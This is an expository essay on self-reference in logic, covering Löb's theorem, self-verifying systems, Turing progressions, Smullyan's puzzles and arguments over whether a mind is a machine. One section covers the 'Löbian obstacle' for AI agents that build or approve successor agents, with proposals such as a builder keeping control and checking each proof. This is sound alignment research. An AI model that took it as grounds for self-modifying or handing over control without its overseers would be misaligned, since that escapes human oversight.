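| Mostowski's | those that do not end in 0=1 | no | yes | yes |
| Rosser's | those with no earlier proof of the negation | in some versions | in some versions, but never together with D2 | yes |
| Feferman's | those that use only admitted axioms | yes | no | yes |

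If PA is consistent, all four rows have the same theorem set.

### Systems with consistency built in

Visser's *Peano's Smart Children* (1989) studies such systems in their own right and describes Feferman's as a procedure that lists the proofs of PA one after another. If a proof of 0=1 turns up, the procedure finds the last axiom in PA's list of axioms that the proof uses, crosses out every proof that uses this axiom or a later one, and skips such proofs from then on. The proofs of the system are the *stable* ones, which the procedure lists and never crosses out. A program can run the procedure, but someone watching it may never be sure that a given proof is stable. Visser notes that a person who knows PA but not its consistency will know of each proof that it is stable, without knowing that all proofs are. Artemov's selector proofs rely on the same gap between the instances and the general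 claim.

Visser cites a result of Feferman's about systems like Rosser's, whose proofs can be checked mechanically. It implies that if such a system proves its own consistency, PA cannot prove that the system's theorems are closed under the axioms and rules of predicate logic. PA can prove this closure for Feferman's system, but checking a proof in that system is not a finite calculation.

Such a system can prove its own consistency, but that does not help it prove its Gödel sentence. Careful can settle more than Plain about its own consistency, but it is no less incomplete. For ordinary provability, PA proves that the Gödel sentence is equivalent to Con(PA). For △, a Gödel sentence is a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬△G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G, by the argument of Gödel's first theorem, although it does prove ¬△(0=1). Some of Visser's systems have at least two such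 sentences that PA cannot prove equivalent to each other.

Shavrukov (1994), in *A smart child of Peano's*, worked out exactly which propositional laws PA proves about □ and a version of Feferman's △. In his version, △A means that for some n the system IΣₙ, which restricts PA's induction to formulas of limited complexity, is consistent and proves A. One of the laws is that if PA proves A, then either △A holds or PA is inconsistent. PA cannot prove the law △A → △△A, which is D3 for △, but Shavrukov showed that it is true.

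### Willard's weak systems

Dan Willard's systems keep a natural description of their own proofs but have weaker arithmetic. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, he takes subtraction and division as basic operations instead of addition and multiplication. His systems can still express that a times b is c, but they do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. The usual proof of the second incompleteness theorem needs this fact to carry out the diagonal construction inside the system.

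Such a system can prove its own consistency for restricted kinds of proof, such as *semantic tableaux*. A tableau proof of A starts from ¬A and breaks it into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. Unlike an ordinary proof, it cannot use a lemma proved earlier. Some systems that also give up the claim that every two numbers have a sum can prove their own consistency for ordinary proofs as well. None of these systems proves its own reflection principle in the usual form.

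Willard's *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) compares two restricted proof methods, tableaux and a version of a method named after Jacques Herbrand. Both prove the same theorems from the same axioms, though a tableau proof may be exponentially shorter. Willard proved that no consistent extension of a certain set of axioms, Ax-3, can prove its own consistency for tableaux. But Ax-3 has a consistent extension that proves its own consistency for Herbrand-style proofs. So a reasoner that uses this extension can prove itself consistent if it uses Herbrand-style proofs but not if it uses tableaux, even though its theorems are the same either way.

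The extension's self-knowledge comes from an added axiom, which states that no contradiction follows from Ax-3 together with this axiom itself. The reasoner therefore assumes its own consistency rather than deriving it from the other axioms. Willard has to prove outside the system that the added axiom introduces no contradiction, and a person who doubts the system will look to that proof.

### Progressions of theories

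A reasoner that accepts T presumably also accepts that T is consistent, so it could add Con(T) as a new axiom. The result has a consistency statement of its own, which it could add next. In his doctoral thesis, Turing studied what happens if one never stops:

- T₀ is T.
- Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ together with Con(Tₙ).
- T_ω, the first stage after all the finite ones, combines everything in T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on.
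- T_ω₊₁ is T_ω together with Con(T_ω), and the process continues.

The labels ω, ω+1 and so on are *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. Walsh (2021) points out in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that the definition does not even determine T_ω₊₁. To write Con(T_ω) as a sentence of arithmetic, one has to choose among many programs or formulas that pick out the axioms of T_ω. A *notation* for an ordinal includes such a choice.

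Turing's completeness theorem is that for every true Π₁ sentence φ, there is a notation for ω+1 under which the theory reached from PA at that stage proves φ.

The Π₁ sentences are the universal sentences of arithmetic, which put every number to a mechanical check. It seems, then, that a reasoner could learn any truth of this kind by repeatedly affirming its own consistency. A simplified version of the proof shows why it can't:

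1. Write a program that lists the axioms of T_ω and at the same time tests the numbers 0, 1, 2, … against the check in φ. If a number ever fails, the program adds 0=1 to the list.
2. Since φ is true, no number fails, and the program lists exactly the axioms of T_ω.
3. PA proves that if some number fails the check, the theory the program lists is inconsistent.
4. The next stage adds the statement that the theory the program lists is consistent. It follows that no number fails, which is φ.

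The infinitely many consistency statements at the earlier stages contribute nothing to the proof of φ. The proof depends entirely on the odd description of the axioms, and nobody can know that it describes T_ω without knowing φ. Although a program can write out such a description for any Π₁ sentence, true or false, no program can list only the descriptions that fit T_ω, because another program could then list all the true Π₁ sentences, which is impossible. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value".

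Feferman extended the result in 1962 by replacing the consistency statements with a stronger principle, "for every x, if F(x) is provable, then F(x)", for each formula F. Every true sentence of arithmetic then becomes provable under some notation. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, consider this a negative result, because Feferman's proof never needs to go beyond one fixed ordinal. Turing had hoped to measure a theorem's depth by the stage at which it first appears, but that cannot work if any true sentence can appear early under a suitable notation.

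Kreisel used the same trick in the theory of consistency proofs. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by a form of induction along an ordering of length ε₀, which is much longer than the ordering of the whole numbers. Kreisel showed that an ordering no longer than 0, 1, 2, … is enough if one may choose how to describe it. His ordering keeps the numbers in their usual order unless one of them codes a proof of 0=1 in PA, in which case all the later ones are reversed. This is the usual order if PA is consistent, but if PA is inconsistent, the reversed part has no first element and induction along the ordering fails. Anyone who assumes that induction works for this ordering has therefore assumed Con(PA).

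### Natural and contrived presentations

It is disputed whether these constructions are more than tricks. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen argued that Con(PA) does not properly express PA's consistency, and that Hilbert's programme therefore survives the second incompleteness theorem. Chow recalls the argument as relying heavily on Rosser's predicate, and was not persuaded that it showed anything wrong with Con(PA).

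Chow's criticism is right if the question is about Plain. Mathematicians do not normally search all the shorter derivations for a refutation before they accept a proof, so a theorem about someone who does is not about them. But a reasoner could work as Careful does. Visser thinks it is philosophically best to count the whole apparatus for generating theorems as part of a system's identity. On that view, Careful is a different system from Plain, and ¬△(0=1) correctly expresses that Careful never accepts 0=1.

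This self-knowledge is real, but it is worth much less than it seems. Careful would avoid 0=1 even if PA were inconsistent, and what it accepted would then depend on which proofs came first. Careful can prove its own consistency, but it cannot prove that it accepts everything PA proves. If PA is consistent, Careful rejects nothing and has the same theorems as Plain. Conversely, if the two have the same theorems, Plain never accepts 0=1 either, so PA is consistent. PA can prove both conditionals, so the claim that Plain and Careful have the same theorems is equivalent in PA to Con(PA). The same is true of Feferman's system. Hilbert wanted to vindicate the mathematics people actually do, and that would still require Con(PA).

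D1–D3 rule out some contrived presentations, such as Rosser's, Mostowski's and Feferman's, but not all. Cheng calls a provability predicate standard if it satisfies all three conditions. Turing's odd descriptions satisfy them, because a program lists the axioms and the rules of proof are the ordinary ones. Henk and Shavrukov (2016) study another predicate that obeys exactly the same propositional laws as ordinary provability in PA. It applies to the same sentences as ordinary provability, but PA cannot prove that it does.

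A stricter test can even select the wrong predicate. Suppose we also require that T prove A whenever it proves □A. The ordinary predicate fails this requirement when T is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), because that theory proves □(0=1) but, if PA is consistent, does not prove 0=1. In *The Absorption Law*, Visser (2018) constructs a special predicate that satisfies this requirement and D1–D3 for any consistent theory of the relevant kind, including unsound ones like this.

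Logicians have not found a general definition of a natural ordinal notation either. Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, show that requiring the ordering to be quickly computable does not help, because a version of Kreisel's trick works in only slightly more than linear time. They then consider orderings that finite automata, which are very simple machines, can recognise, and conclude that this restriction is also inadequate.

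The distinction may still be real. Walsh describes how the theories mathematicians use in practice, from weak arithmetic to strong set theories, line up in a single order of consistency strength, though logicians can construct artificial theories that do not fit into it. He allows that this pattern could be an illusion caused by too few examples. Logicians have also partly realised Turing's plan of classifying theorems by depth, using a fixed notation that everyone regards as natural.

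A reasoner can judge a presentation by asking what it would have to know to see that the presentation fits. It can check the usual description of PA's axioms just by comparing it with the axioms it uses, but to check Turing's description it has to know φ, the sentence it hoped to prove. A reasoner that already knows φ can safely accept Turing's description but will learn nothing about φ from it.

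## Whether a reasoner can trust whatever it proves

A reasoner that describes its own proofs in the ordinary way can check that the description fits, but Löb's theorem then limits what it can prove about those proofs. When a consistent system T models the reasoner, the theorem bears directly on two of the five self-questions, "If I prove A, is A true?" and "Will I ever prove A?"

T proves □A → A only when it already proves A. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) derives a constructive form of this result, in which a computable procedure turns any proof of □A → A into a proof of A. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to solve the open problem of how long the shortest proof of A can be, given the length of the proof of □A → A.

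If T is consistent, it can't prove that it will never prove A, whatever A is. If T proved ¬□A, it would also prove □A → A, and therefore A by Löb's theorem. It would then prove □A, which contradicts ¬□A. The unprovability of Con(T) is the case where A is 0=1.

This holds even for sentences that T has refuted. If someone who has just proved a sentence false adds, as would be natural, that she will never prove it true, she is assuming that she is consistent.

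When T proves A, it also proves □A, so it can answer yes when asked whether it proves A. Whether a yes can be trusted depends on T. PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) proves □A for every sentence A, so it answers yes every time. If PA is consistent, some of those answers are false, because the extended theory does not prove every sentence.

An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out. Someone who doubted a theory T would therefore learn nothing about its reliability from finding that T proves Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

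### Smullyan's reasoners

The logician Raymond Smullyan turned these results into puzzles in his book *Forever Undecided*. The puzzles take place on an island where every native is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight."

The visitor has a problem only if he reasons about this, so Smullyan specifies how well his reasoners can reason. A reasoner of type 1 believes all tautologies, and if he believes X and "if X then Y", he believes Y. A reasoner of type 4 does the same, and whenever he believes X, he also believes that he believes X. He also knows that his beliefs follow these rules. His beliefs then satisfy D1–D3, with "he believes" in place of □.

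Suppose a visitor of type 4 believes that he himself is consistent. He reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that this native is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I do believe it, so my beliefs will be inconsistent.
3. But I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
4. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.

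The visitor now believes that the native is a knight, and believes that he believes it. By line 3 he also believes that he will never believe it, so he has become inconsistent. Without believing in his own consistency, he could only have concluded that *if* he is consistent, he will never believe the native is a knight. That conclusion would not have made him inconsistent.

A reasoner who knows some arithmetic can't avoid the problem by staying away from the island, because the Gödel sentence G plays the same role as the native's remark.

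In Smullyan's version of Löb's theorem, a doctor tells a patient of type 4 that a cure for rheumatism will work if the patient believes it will, and the patient trusts the doctor. A native then says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, you will believe that the cure will work." The patient reasons that if he believed the native was a knight, he would believe this remark and know that he believed the native was a knight. He would then expect to believe in the cure and, by the doctor's principle, conclude that it will work. The patient infers that the native's remark is true and that the native is a knight. Now that he believes this, the same steps lead him to believe that the cure will work, although he has no medical evidence beyond the doctor's conditional.

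Smullyan calls a reasoner *modest* if he believes "if I believe X, then X" only if he believes X. Löb's theorem implies that a type 4 reasoner who can form the necessary self-referential sentences is modest.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several logics of knowledge and belief commonly used in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when the agent can form self-referential sentences about what it knows or believes. In the usual logics of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this about itself. In a standard logic of belief, the agent believes that its own beliefs are consistent. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

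### Handing over to a successor

Modesty causes trouble for an agent that wants to build a replacement or rewrite its own program. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it would approve of building a similar agent, which would approve of building another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* says that agents with the same axioms have trust when an earlier one can prove that the later ones' conclusions will be true.

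*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats tiling as part of a wider problem of delegation, which also includes humans trying to build an AI system they can trust to help them. In the harder versions, the successor is more intelligent than its builder.

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam. People send it an endless sequence of schedules for releasing water, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. It carries out schedule a only after proving Safe(a) in T, where Safe(a) means that schedule a won't flood the valley. The agent can also build a faster successor, which will carry out any schedule a it receives as soon as it proves Safe(a) in T. Building the successor is an action too, so the agent must first prove that everything the successor does will be safe.

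Once the successor is running, its builder can easily check its proofs. If the successor proves Safe(12), the builder can read the proof line by line and so prove Safe(12) too.

To approve the successor in advance, the builder needs to prove that for every a, if the successor carries out a, then Safe(a). By studying the successor's program, it can prove that for every a, if the successor carries out a, then □Safe(a). To get from this to Safe(a), it needs □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every a, but T proves this only for schedules that it can already prove safe.

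Even in the most obvious case, the builder can't prove that the successor will avoid an unsafe schedule. Suppose schedule 7 opens all the gates at once, and T proves ¬Safe(7). To show that the successor will never carry out schedule 7, the builder has to prove that T will never prove Safe(7). A consistent T can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in T. The builder has no proof that T is consistent, and if T is inconsistent, the successor will eventually find a "proof" that schedule 7 is safe.

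### Why each generation needs a weaker system

The builder can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle from Feferman's 1962 theorem, that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and T₃ extends T₂. An agent that uses T₃ can prove that every schedule T₂ proves safe really is safe, so it can approve a successor that uses T₂. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The chain ends there because an agent that uses T₀ can't approve a successor that also uses T₀.

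Using a different system for the successor doesn't remove the difficulty. For an agent using T to approve a successor that uses a system S, T must prove that S never proves Safe(7). T then also proves that S is consistent, since an inconsistent S would prove everything. If S contained all of T's axioms, and T could verify this, T would prove its own consistency. So S must lack something that T has.

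Starting from a higher level only delays the point at which the line of successors runs out. An agent could use T_ω, which combines all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It could approve a successor that uses T₁₀₀₀ or T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, but it would have to choose one of these levels, and the line would then run out after that many further handovers. A line that starts from any later ordinal also runs out, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. This is especially awkward for an agent that builds successors to be more capable than itself.

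### Four proposed repairs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to continue the line of agents forever. The mathematician Nik Weaver explains in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that in these constructions each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

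In one construction, the system of agent n contains PA and the principle that, if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in set theory, everything the system of agent n+1 proves is true. Agent n can check the condition by a finite calculation. If set theory is consistent, the check succeeds and the agent can approve its successor. Each system is still weaker than the one before in the sense just described, but the sequence never reaches PA.

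The agent can use this method to approve its tenth descendant or its thousandth, but not all of its descendants at once, because it would need to know that the check succeeds for every n, which is the consistency of set theory. The condition works because it is true for every number and the agents can't prove that it is. It doesn't depend on anything about dams or on whether the agents deserve to be trusted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that their methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

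Weaver restricts what the successor may do. He observes that it is harder for an agent to give its successor general permission to act than to accept the successor's judgement that one particular action is allowed. If the successor may think but not act, the first agent only has to accept such judgements. A machine that modifies itself could, for instance, rewrite the part of its program that looks for proofs but leave alone the part that decides when to act.

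The first agent still needs a way to accept a single judgement if it knows only that a proof exists and hasn't seen it. Weaver solves this by adding a predicate for *assertibility* to PA and letting agents act when it is assertible that an action is good. His systems can prove that all their own theorems are assertible. They can't also prove that whatever is assertible is true, because the visitor's contradiction would then return. The agent therefore has general trust in its own reasoning, but it trusts its theorems only to be assertible, which is weaker than trusting them to be true.

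Another approach gives up the demand for proof. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong noted that Löb's theorem poses no such obstacle to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that any of them tile. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it received its evidence. Such an agent can hand over the dam if the expected benefits are great enough, without proving that its successor will never flood the valley. It does need reasonable probabilities for mathematical sentences it hasn't yet proved or refuted, which logical induction is designed to supply.

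### Grounded arithmetic

The computer scientist Bryan Ford changes the logic so that "A or not A" no longer holds for every sentence A, as it does in classical logic. In his *grounded arithmetic*, one may assert a statement only if a computation that finishes supports it. If the computation never finishes, the system proves neither the statement nor its negation. The sentence "This sentence is false" is then harmless, because its computation never finishes.

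*Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) presents a version called RGA that can also reason about its own proof search. In RGA, "for every x, F(x)" is true if the system's search finds a proof of F(x) with x left as a variable, and false if it refutes F(x) for some number. RGA is much stronger than Willard's self-verifying systems in one respect, since it proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product.

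RGA gives up part of ordinary reasoning with "or" and "if". In RGA, a general claim need not be either true or false. Ordinary logic also lets one assume any A, derive B, and conclude "if A then B", but RGA allows this only when A has a definite truth value. Smullyan's visitor uses the unrestricted rule when he supposes that he will come to believe the native, and Löb's theorem relies on similar reasoning about □B, so neither argument works in RGA as it stands.

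This doesn't mean that RGA proves its own reliability. Ford proves that RGA is consistent, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked his proof, but Isabelle/HOL uses classical logic, so a person who relies on this proof is trusting a different system from RGA.

In *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026), Ford goes further and defines truth for the whole language of RGA inside RGA, which Tarski's theorem rules out for a consistent classical system. He shows that whenever RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true. Like D1, this result covers each formula separately, but the builder of the dam's successor needs a proof inside the system of the single general statement that everything the system proves is true. Ford's result doesn't provide that proof, and he also shows that RGA can prove every numerical instance of some general claims without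 proving the claims themselves. He lists the consistency of RGA among the theorems *about* the system.

Artemov discusses a later paper, Ford's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (2026), which does derive a general consistency sentence. According to Artemov, Ford does this by adding a rule called adoption, which turns RGA into a strictly stronger system, RGA⁺. On this account, an agent that reasons in RGA would have to move to a stronger system before it could approve a successor that reasons in RGA. Agents that use classical arithmetic are in the same position.

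RGA also can't certify that its own unlimited searches have definite answers, so it may be unable to assert even that it either will or won't prove A. *Idealizing Useful Fictions in Omega Grounded Arithmetic* (Ford, 2026) adds one rule to fill this gap. If the system certifies that every numerical instance of a general claim has a definite answer, the new rule certifies that the general claim has one too. In the resulting system, OGA, the Gödel sentence is neither provable nor refutable, though adding it as an axiom causes no contradiction. OGA can thus certify that some questions have answers it can't find.

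### Checking one proof at a time

One might object that the builder does not need general approval. By explicit reflection, T can infer A from any particular proof of A, so an agent that has checked the proof only has to trust T. The builder could keep control of the gates and have the successor send it proofs. A dangerous schedule would then get through only if T proved something false, a risk the builder already took when it worked alone. Checking a proof is usually much less work than finding one, so a slow builder may well keep up with a fast successor.

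For a dam, this is probably the best arrangement, and it is close to what Weaver proposes. It works less well if the successor has to act before the builder can read the proof, or has to keep working after the builder has gone. The builder could copy its proof checker into the successor, but it would then face the general question again, because it would have to decide in advance whether everything that passes the check will be safe.

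The builder could also copy the checker and hand over without proving anything. People do something similar when they rely on PA. A mathematician expects the theorems she proves tomorrow to be true, though she has no proof of this in PA. Such a proof would not reassure her anyway, because an inconsistent system would contain one too. On this view, the builder's trouble comes from its rule that it may act only on a proof in T. One could add an exception that lets it build any successor that uses T and follows the same rules, including the exception. Any mistake the successor then made because of a false theorem of T would be one the builder could have made too.

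I find no logical fault in this exception, but it is narrow.

It covers only successors that keep both T and the rule. A builder that wanted its successor to adopt a better system, or to act on strong evidence when no proof is available, would have to judge that successor by some standard other than proof in T.

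## Whether a reasoner can know which program it is

The dam's builder had to know that it used the system T before it could hand over to a successor that also used T. Its designers could have told it. A mathematician who wonders whether she is a machine has no designers to tell her, so she might try to discover her program by reasoning about herself. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a 1967 critique of Lucas, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that if I am a Turing machine, I may be unable to know which one, because of Gödel's theorem. Gödel had seen this possibility in 1951, and the logician William Reinhardt turned it into a theorem in the 1980s.

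### A symbol for "I know that"

Reinhardt added a symbol K to the language of arithmetic, with K(A) meaning "I know A". To know a sentence, in this sense, is to be able in principle to prove it with mathematical certainty. The arithmetical sentences for which K(A) holds therefore make up the set K of Gödel's disjunction. Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* uses a system of this kind called EA, for epistemic arithmetic. It has the axioms of PA and four principles about knowledge:

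- I know every truth of logic.
- If I know A → B and I know A, then I know B.
- If I know A, then A is true. In symbols, K(A) → A.
- If I know A, then I know that I know A.

The reasoner also knows all of these axioms, including K(A) → A for every A, so she knows that she is never wrong.

These assumptions are strong, since they imply that the reasoner knows every truth of logic, and most of those contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants the assumptions to give the opponents of mechanism every advantage. If the opponents still cannot show that this reasoner surpasses every machine, that failure seriously weakens their case.

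The principles are those of the modal logic S4, with K in place of □. T's provability operator can't satisfy them, but K can, because no axiom of EA connects K with a particular formal system. A larger system, EAT, adds a truth predicate for the sentences of EA, so it can express general statements about everything the reasoner knows.

### Three claims about being a machine

Number all the programs, and let W_e be the set of arithmetical sentences that program number e lists. "I am program e" is short here for K = W_e, which means that I know exactly the arithmetical sentences that program e lists. Reinhardt distinguished three claims:

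| Claim | In symbols | Can it be added to EAT without contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| I am some program | ∃e (K = W_e) | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| I know that I am some program | K(∃e (K = W_e)) | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a program that I know I am | ∃e K(K = W_e) | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims differ only in the order of "I know" and "there is". Someone can know that some ticket will win a lottery without knowing which one. In the same way, a reasoner may be certain that she is a machine without being certain which one.

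Reinhardt conjectured that EAT is consistent with a reasoner knowing that it is some program, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. The two consistency results show that no argument from the axioms of EAT can prove that we are not machines, though they don't show that anyone is one. Lucas and Penrose would need an assumption beyond those of EAT, and Koellner finds no such assumption in their early arguments.

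Reinhardt also proved a version of Gödel's claim that if someone can prove a system sound, she can also prove something that the system cannot. By a companion theorem, if the axioms imply, for each sentence A, that I know "if I know A, then the system proves A", then I can never know that the system is consistent.

EAT also proves Gödel's disjunction, that either no formal system has K as its theorem set or there are absolutely undecidable sentences. Koellner thinks this vindicates, at least in some sense, Gödel's description of the disjunction as a mathematically established fact. The proof does not remove Avron's doubt about whether K is a definite set, because EAT assumes that each sentence K(A) is either true or false.

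### Knowing one's program or knowing that one is never wrong

Why can't there be a program that I know I am? Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short version of Reinhardt's proof. Suppose I know that I am program e. The diagonalization lemma supplies a sentence g for which PA proves that g is true if and only if program e never lists g. I can then reason as follows:

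1. Suppose g is false. Then program e lists g.
2. I know exactly what program e lists, so I know g.
3. Whatever I know is true, so g is true, which contradicts line 1.
4. Therefore g is true.

I have proved g from things I know, so I know g. Since I am program e, program e lists g. But g is true, so program e never lists g, which is a contradiction.

This proof needs only one sentence, g, so a reasoner who knows that K(g) → g can't even know "I know g if and only if program e lists g". She can use line 3 only because she *knows* that K(g) → g; it would not be enough for her never to be wrong.

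Alexander points out that Reinhardt built the machine's knowledge that it knows only truths into his rules without listing it separately. Alexander therefore considers machines that know only truths but need not know this about themselves. Such a machine can know its own program or know that it is never wrong, but not both. He constructs one machine of each kind.

**A machine can know that it is never wrong.** Let Σ consist of PA, the principle K(A) → A and basic axioms saying that the machine knows logic and arithmetic and can draw inferences. The machine lists everything that follows from Σ, including K(A) → A. The harder part is checking that the axioms are true of this machine. Alexander first interprets K(A) as "A is true and follows from Σ". All the axioms in Σ hold under this interpretation, so everything that follows from them is true. The words "is true and" are therefore redundant,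 and K(A) holds exactly when the machine lists A.

A machine can know its own program. For each number e, there is a set of axioms that contains PA and the basic axioms about knowledge, but not K(A) → A, and adds "I know A if and only if program e lists A". A second program can list everything that follows from these axioms. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is some e for which program e lists exactly the same sentences as this second program. If the machine knows just those sentences, its axioms, including the one about program e, are true of it. It therefore never lists a falsehood, although it can't prove this about itself.

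The text of the first machine's program is easy to write, and anyone who follows Alexander's proof can be certain that the machine lists what that program lists. The machine itself can't be certain of this because it can't combine two pieces of information, either of which it could have without the other.

The second machine resembles the dam's builder. Once the machine knows which program determines what it knows, K works like an ordinary provability operator, so Löb's theorem applies.

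Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, mentions another obstacle. Henry Rice proved a theorem which implies that no mechanical test can separate the programs that list exactly K from the rest. Someone who knows that she is some program therefore can't use such a test to find out which one. This rules out a general method of search, but a reasoner could still know its own program, as Alexander's second machine does.

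### Penrose supposes "I am F"

Penrose's first argument ruled out only algorithms that people can know to be sound. His second, from *Shadows of the Mind*, is meant to work even if nobody knows which system captures our reasoning. Given any formal system F, he doesn't claim to be F or to know that F is sound. He only supposes that he is F and draws conclusions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs the argument in steps like these:

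1. If I am F, then F is sound, because I prove only truths.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". If I am F, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
3. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. F′ proves a sentence exactly when F proves "if I am F, then" that sentence. So if I am F, F does not prove "if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true".
5. But I have just proved that conditional, in line 3.
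6. So if I am F, F proves it, which contradicts line 4. Therefore I am not F.

F could have been any formal system, so Penrose concludes that he is not a formal system. This would refute even the claim "I am some program", which Reinhardt showed to be consistent with EAT. Penrose's argument must therefore use something that EAT does not provide.

In EAT, K attaches directly to a sentence, but Penrose needs K to be a predicate of code numbers, like the proof predicate, because he reasons about everything he can prove, including sentences about what he can prove. He also needs two principles about this predicate: line 1 uses K(A) → A, and line 5 uses the rule that once I have proved A, I may conclude K(A). John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the early 1960s that these principles contradict each other. The diagonalization lemma gives a sentence s that is equivalent to ¬K(s). If K(s) held,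 s would be true, and so K(s) would not hold. So K(s) does not hold, which makes s true. This proves s, and the rule then gives K(s), which is a contradiction.

Anything can therefore be proved from Penrose's premises, including that he is F. The contradiction arises without any assumption about F, so we can't conclude anything about machines from it. David Chalmers noticed the problem in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, his 1995 review of Penrose's book, and Shapiro developed it in 2003 in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*. On Shapiro's analysis, the argument seems to need unrestricted predicates for truth and knowability, which make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting them either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. Per Lindström, who wrote about the argument in 2001 and 2006, also found it inconclusive.

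Stern examines several restrictions on the two principles. If they apply only to sentences of arithmetic, lines 2 and 5 fail, because "I am F" is not a sentence of arithmetic. One could instead exclude only the paradoxical sentences. But F could then carry out Penrose's reasoning only if a program could recognise those sentences, and the more promising ways of separating them from the rest do not allow this. The conditional in line 5 may also be among the sentences excluded.

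### A theory of truth that leaves the question open

According to Hao Wang, Gödel expected that a solution to paradoxes like Montague's would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this idea with a system, DTK, that combines axioms for K with a theory of truth by Feferman in which the truth predicate may apply to sentences that contain it. K can then be a predicate, as Penrose requires, because the theory of truth prevents the paradox.

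According to Cheng's summary, DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument fails in it. DTK also can't prove or refute that the mind surpasses every machine, or that there are absolutely undecidable sentences, even if both claims concern only arithmetic. Koellner suggests that these two claims, if definite at all, may be about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as one could find.

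That suggestion goes further than the theorems, since DTK is only one theory of truth and logicians have not agreed on the best one. Stern constructs another in which Penrose's general strategy yields a sound argument that the mind can't be mechanised. He does not believe the conclusion on that basis, because the argument depends on a pathological feature of the theory. To fulfil Gödel's hope, someone would have to derive his conclusion from a solution to the paradoxes that people have independent reason to accept, and nobody has yet done so.

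### Programs with the same outputs

The discussion so far concerns only which sentences the reasoner can prove. By this standard, Direct would count as knowing its own program if it knew that it printed the same theorems as Detour, but a full answer to "Which program am I?" would have to distinguish the two programs.

Reinhardt's impossibility result still holds if the program must match how the reasoner works as well as what she outputs. If she knew that she worked step by step as program e does, she could infer that she knew exactly what program e lists, and the contradiction would follow as before. The consistency results carry over less easily. Carlson showed that a reasoner can consistently know that some program has her outputs, but this does not imply that she can consistently know that some program works as she does.

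Alexander's second machine also knows less than the phrase "its own program" suggests. Kleene's theorem guarantees only that program e has the same outputs as the program that lists the machine's axioms and their consequences, so the two may be different programs. One can make them identical by writing the listing program so that it contains a copy of its own text and uses that text as e. Even then, the machine's axioms would still describe only what the program lists.

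If the model includes the reasoner's explicit proofs, whether Alexander's dichotomy holds depends on what "I am never wrong" means. It holds if this means K(A) → A, which covers every possible proof of A at once, but not if it means the explicit principle "if n is a proof of A, then A", taken separately for each n. PA proves every instance of the explicit principle and can also describe its own proof system correctly. The derivation of the contradiction fails at line 3, because the reasoner learns from "program e lists g" only that some proof of g exists, and she needs a particular proof to apply the explicit principle. So a reasoner can know her program and trust each of her proofs individually. This weaker form of trust doesn't help Penrose's argument, because the Gödel sentence of F′ states that no proof of it exists.

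### Agents that make mistakes

K(A) → A rules out error, but actual reasoners make mistakes. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains a theorem, first published in 2006, about agents that may be wrong about almost everything. The agent can be a person, a machine or a group. It examines a program S that outputs answers about whether other programs halt. S's answers may also be wrong, or S may never output one.

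One can mechanically build a program S′ from S such that S never correctly determines whether S′ halts. S′ runs S on the question of whether S′ will halt. If S outputs "yes", S′ runs forever. If S outputs "no", S′ halts. If S never outputs an answer, S′ waits forever.

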